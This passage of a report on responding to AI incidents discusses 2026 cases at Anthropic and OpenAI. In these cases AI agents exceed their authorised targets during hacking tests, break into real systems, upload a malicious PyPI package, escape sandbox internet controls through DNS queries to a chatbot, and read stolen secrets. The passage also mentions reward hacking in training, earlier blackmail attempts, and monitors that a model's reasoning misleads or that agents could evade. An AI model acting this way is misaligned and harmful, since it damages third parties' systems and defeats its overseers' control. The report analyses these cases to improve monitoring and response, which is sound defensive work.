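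These are upper limits, because preparation rarely removes a step completely. If it only halved the 30 days in the first example, the response would take 85 days. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If engineers can start on the repair while managers are still deciding, a quicker decision may save no time.

### Explaining what a model did

After an ordinary break-in, investigators need to know how the intruder got in and what he touched. When the intruder is an AI agent, its developer also needs to know why it acted as it did, or the same thing may happen in the next test.

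Anthropic's own incidents show how long an investigation can take. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic later reported that this search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

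Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed what it had told them, that they were in a simulation without internet access. More than a month later, it concluded that their reasoning was biased toward carrying on. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Anthropic showed the evidence from that incident, one piece at a time, to other copies of the same model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized about 1 percent as real.

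Investigators can't simply rerun an AI incident as they might rerun a program that crashed. Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed what the model saw and let it continue many times, with another AI model simulating the outside world. The model might misbehave in these replays partly because it was continuing harmful behavior already in the transcript. Asking the model to explain its behavior was also inconclusive, because its answers changed with the wording of the question.

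Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It has given METR access to its staff and records for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic already had the transcripts, which a playbook can make sure engineers save, but it lacked a reliable way to use them to find a cause.

### Filters, rollbacks and retraining

The quickest repair is often a filter, a separate program that checks what a model is about to do, but it doesn't remove the tendency that caused the trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a filter that the company had put into its test environments by 31 August, a month after disclosing the incidents. If the filter detects a model trying to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

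If a model develops a bad behavior during training, its developer can sometimes go back to a copy saved before the behavior appeared. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to raise its honesty score by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic also had to change the training tasks, because otherwise the model could have learned the same behaviors again.

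Repairing the practice tasks on a large scale took longer. By spring, Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks and the software that ran them, and spent about a month rebuilding that software. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to solve.

Sometimes a problem is fixed only when a new model is released. OpenAI reported that on a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases, while the new GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra came out on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, but it was already in development. A new model built to fix a problem would take longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra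 System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

Anthropic's newer models improved less. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than in normal use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Other problems may respond better to retraining. According to Blockport's *Anthropic*, the company announced that in its own testing, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had passed its main simulated tests for blackmail, which some earlier models had attempted.

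Engineers can prepare for some of these repairs by saving copies of a model often during training so that they can roll back to an earlier one, but knowing whom to call does not make training faster.

### Copies nobody can recall

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. Suppose 10,000 people download one, and a researcher finds that it will write working ransomware for anyone who asks. She calls the developer, who takes the model off its website within an hour, but the 10,000 copies still work. Many of their owners might switch to a corrected version, but criminals who want ransomware won't.

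The response never ends for those copies, however quickly the researcher reached the developer. Her call can still limit further downloads and warn people who want to be warned. But anyone who downloads a corrected version can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

Closed models are easier to withdraw than downloadable ones, but withdrawing them may only help temporarily. On common benchmarks, the best downloadable models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a company withdraws a closed model because it is too good at hacking, people may be able to download one with similar skills within a year.

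Being able to recall released models would also have drawbacks. Hugging Face relied on a downloaded model to analyze the July attack, and no company could have switched that model off halfway through. This is a reason not to treat every release as a mistake. But since a developer can't undo a release, it has to do most of its testing beforehand.

### Waiting to restart

Making an AI system safe to restart can take weeks, even if stopping it takes minutes. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used to run training tasks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It also paused many other uses of its most advanced models, then reviewed each one to decide which could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI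 development over safety concerns. OpenAI let some research continue under restrictions.

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing them well.

| Company | What it paused | How long | What the restart waited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger barriers around research systems, and wider monitoring |
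| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller trial runs and more evidence of good behavior |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Closing a gap in its internet controls and testing for others |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | Over by 31 August | New safety practices for the partners |
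| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some parts still paused on 31 August | A new filter and, for some parts, a manual review |

The 11-day figure comes from OpenAI, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The count starts on 20 September, when an agent got around the company's internet controls. OpenAI stopped that agent's training run the same day but decided to pause the rest of the work later, so the wider pause was somewhat shorter than 11 days.

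OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet, and the company closed those routes before restarting. When it restarted tests in early July, by contrast, agents were back on the internet within a day. A faster restart in October might have had the same result.

Outsiders haven't fully confirmed that OpenAI's systems are now safe. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

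A pause in training mainly hurts the developer, and the public may be safer while it lasts. That changes when people depend on the system. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure have to run continuously and offer few opportunities for testing. If a hospital's scheduling assistant has to stay off for two weeks, patients miss appointments. The hospital can prepare a backup way to schedule appointments, which makes the wait less harmful but no shorter.

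### Creating the power to act

Some responses need legal authority that the responders don't have. For example, some registries wanted court orders before they would block Conficker's domain names.

New laws take much longer to come into force than most incidents last. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and after the latest postponement, the last of its duties for high-risk systems will start more than seven years later. California's AI safety law, SB 53, was much faster, but the three months between the governor signing it in September 2025 and it taking effect in January 2026 were still longer than the whole Hugging Face incident.

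Governments can move faster when they use powers they already have. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, was running within two months of the president's order. That order invited companies to join, but forcing them to hand over their records would probably have required legislation.

Organizations can also agree in advance on who has the authority to act. A hospital's contract with an AI supplier could allow the hospital's engineer to cut off the supplier's agent without asking, or require the supplier to stop it for a day at the national team's request. Such a clause could shorten a decision from days of negotiation to minutes. But it binds only the contract's signatories, so it would have done little for most of the victims of 2026.

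### Incidents faster than people

The Slammer worm reached most of its victims within ten minutes, too fast for people to coordinate a response by phone. People can still prepare for such incidents by automating the first decision about how to respond.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) later described this pause as automatic and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

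Together the two limits allow an agent about an hour. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown. At a steady pace, they would have read about 170 in the first hour, so the new limits might have protected more than 80 percent of the secrets. An hour would still be far too long for something as fast as Slammer. Anthropic's filter is better suited to such speed because it checks each action before the agent takes it.

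OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in a real incident on 20 September. An agent in training was searching a stored copy of the web for information about someone who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it found it could send questions to a public chatbot through the Domain Name System. It tested this by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run didn't stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

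The agent seems to have done little harm, but a company that relies on an automatic shutdown needs to test it as often as it checks its phone numbers. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model, although the training had already penalized this kind of behavior.

An automatic shutdown can also stop too much. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways a shutdown can go wrong: nobody orders it, somebody orders it needlessly, it comes too late, or it lasts too long. A more sensitive alarm makes missed and late shutdowns less likely but causes more needless ones.

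Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, and agents do something dangerous in 10 of them. Its monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless tests, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alarms are then real. At half an hour per alarm, staff will spend about 500 hours checking them, and they may start assuming that new alarms are false. Anthropic's reviewers made this kind of mistake with training tasks, dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms.

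Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because the agents are supposed to attack things. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth, but it doesn't use them in such tests because they flag too much. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would have flagged only about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 percent.

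Warning the agent would be less disruptive than shutting it down. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. A reminder may help, but someone still has to be able to shut the agent down.

### Why AI incidents might be quicker to resolve

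Some features of AI should make incident response faster than it was for older software. The most important may be that many people use AI models that run on the developer's own computers, so the time to adopt a fix could fall from weeks to about a day. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that developers can switch off their own research systems quickly, but weaker evidence that they would do the same with a model that thousands of businesses rely on, which they may be much more reluctant to withdraw.

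There are few leading developers, so a handful of calls might reach whoever launched a particular agent. Finding the victims is a bigger job. OpenAI, for example, has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Having so few developers mostly reduces the time needed to make contact, which a good contact network would reduce anyway.

AI can also speed up diagnosis, at least when that means searching records. In Anthropic's larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out. Reading them at one minute each would have taken a person more than 150,000 hours. But the first AI search had missed an incident, and the larger one didn't reveal why the models behaved as they did.

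The evidence that AI speeds up repairs is more mixed. OpenAI's agents found flaws quickly enough for the company to fix them during its September pause. One was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported it. They lacked a reason to publish the fix until AI discovered the danger.

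To see how these effects combine, suppose that in the 100-day incident, hosting cuts adoption to one day and AI halves the time spent on diagnosis and repair. The halving is a guess.

| Step | Days at first | With hosting and AI | With preparation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contact | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Decision | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Repair | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
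| Adoption | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 31 |

Preparation saves 30 days whether or not AI speeds up the technical work. If AI does, preparation would make the response about twice as fast instead of 1.4 times as fast, because contact and decision would take up almost half of the 61 days. A response team's contact list would therefore become more valuable. The time saved in adoption doesn't apply to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.
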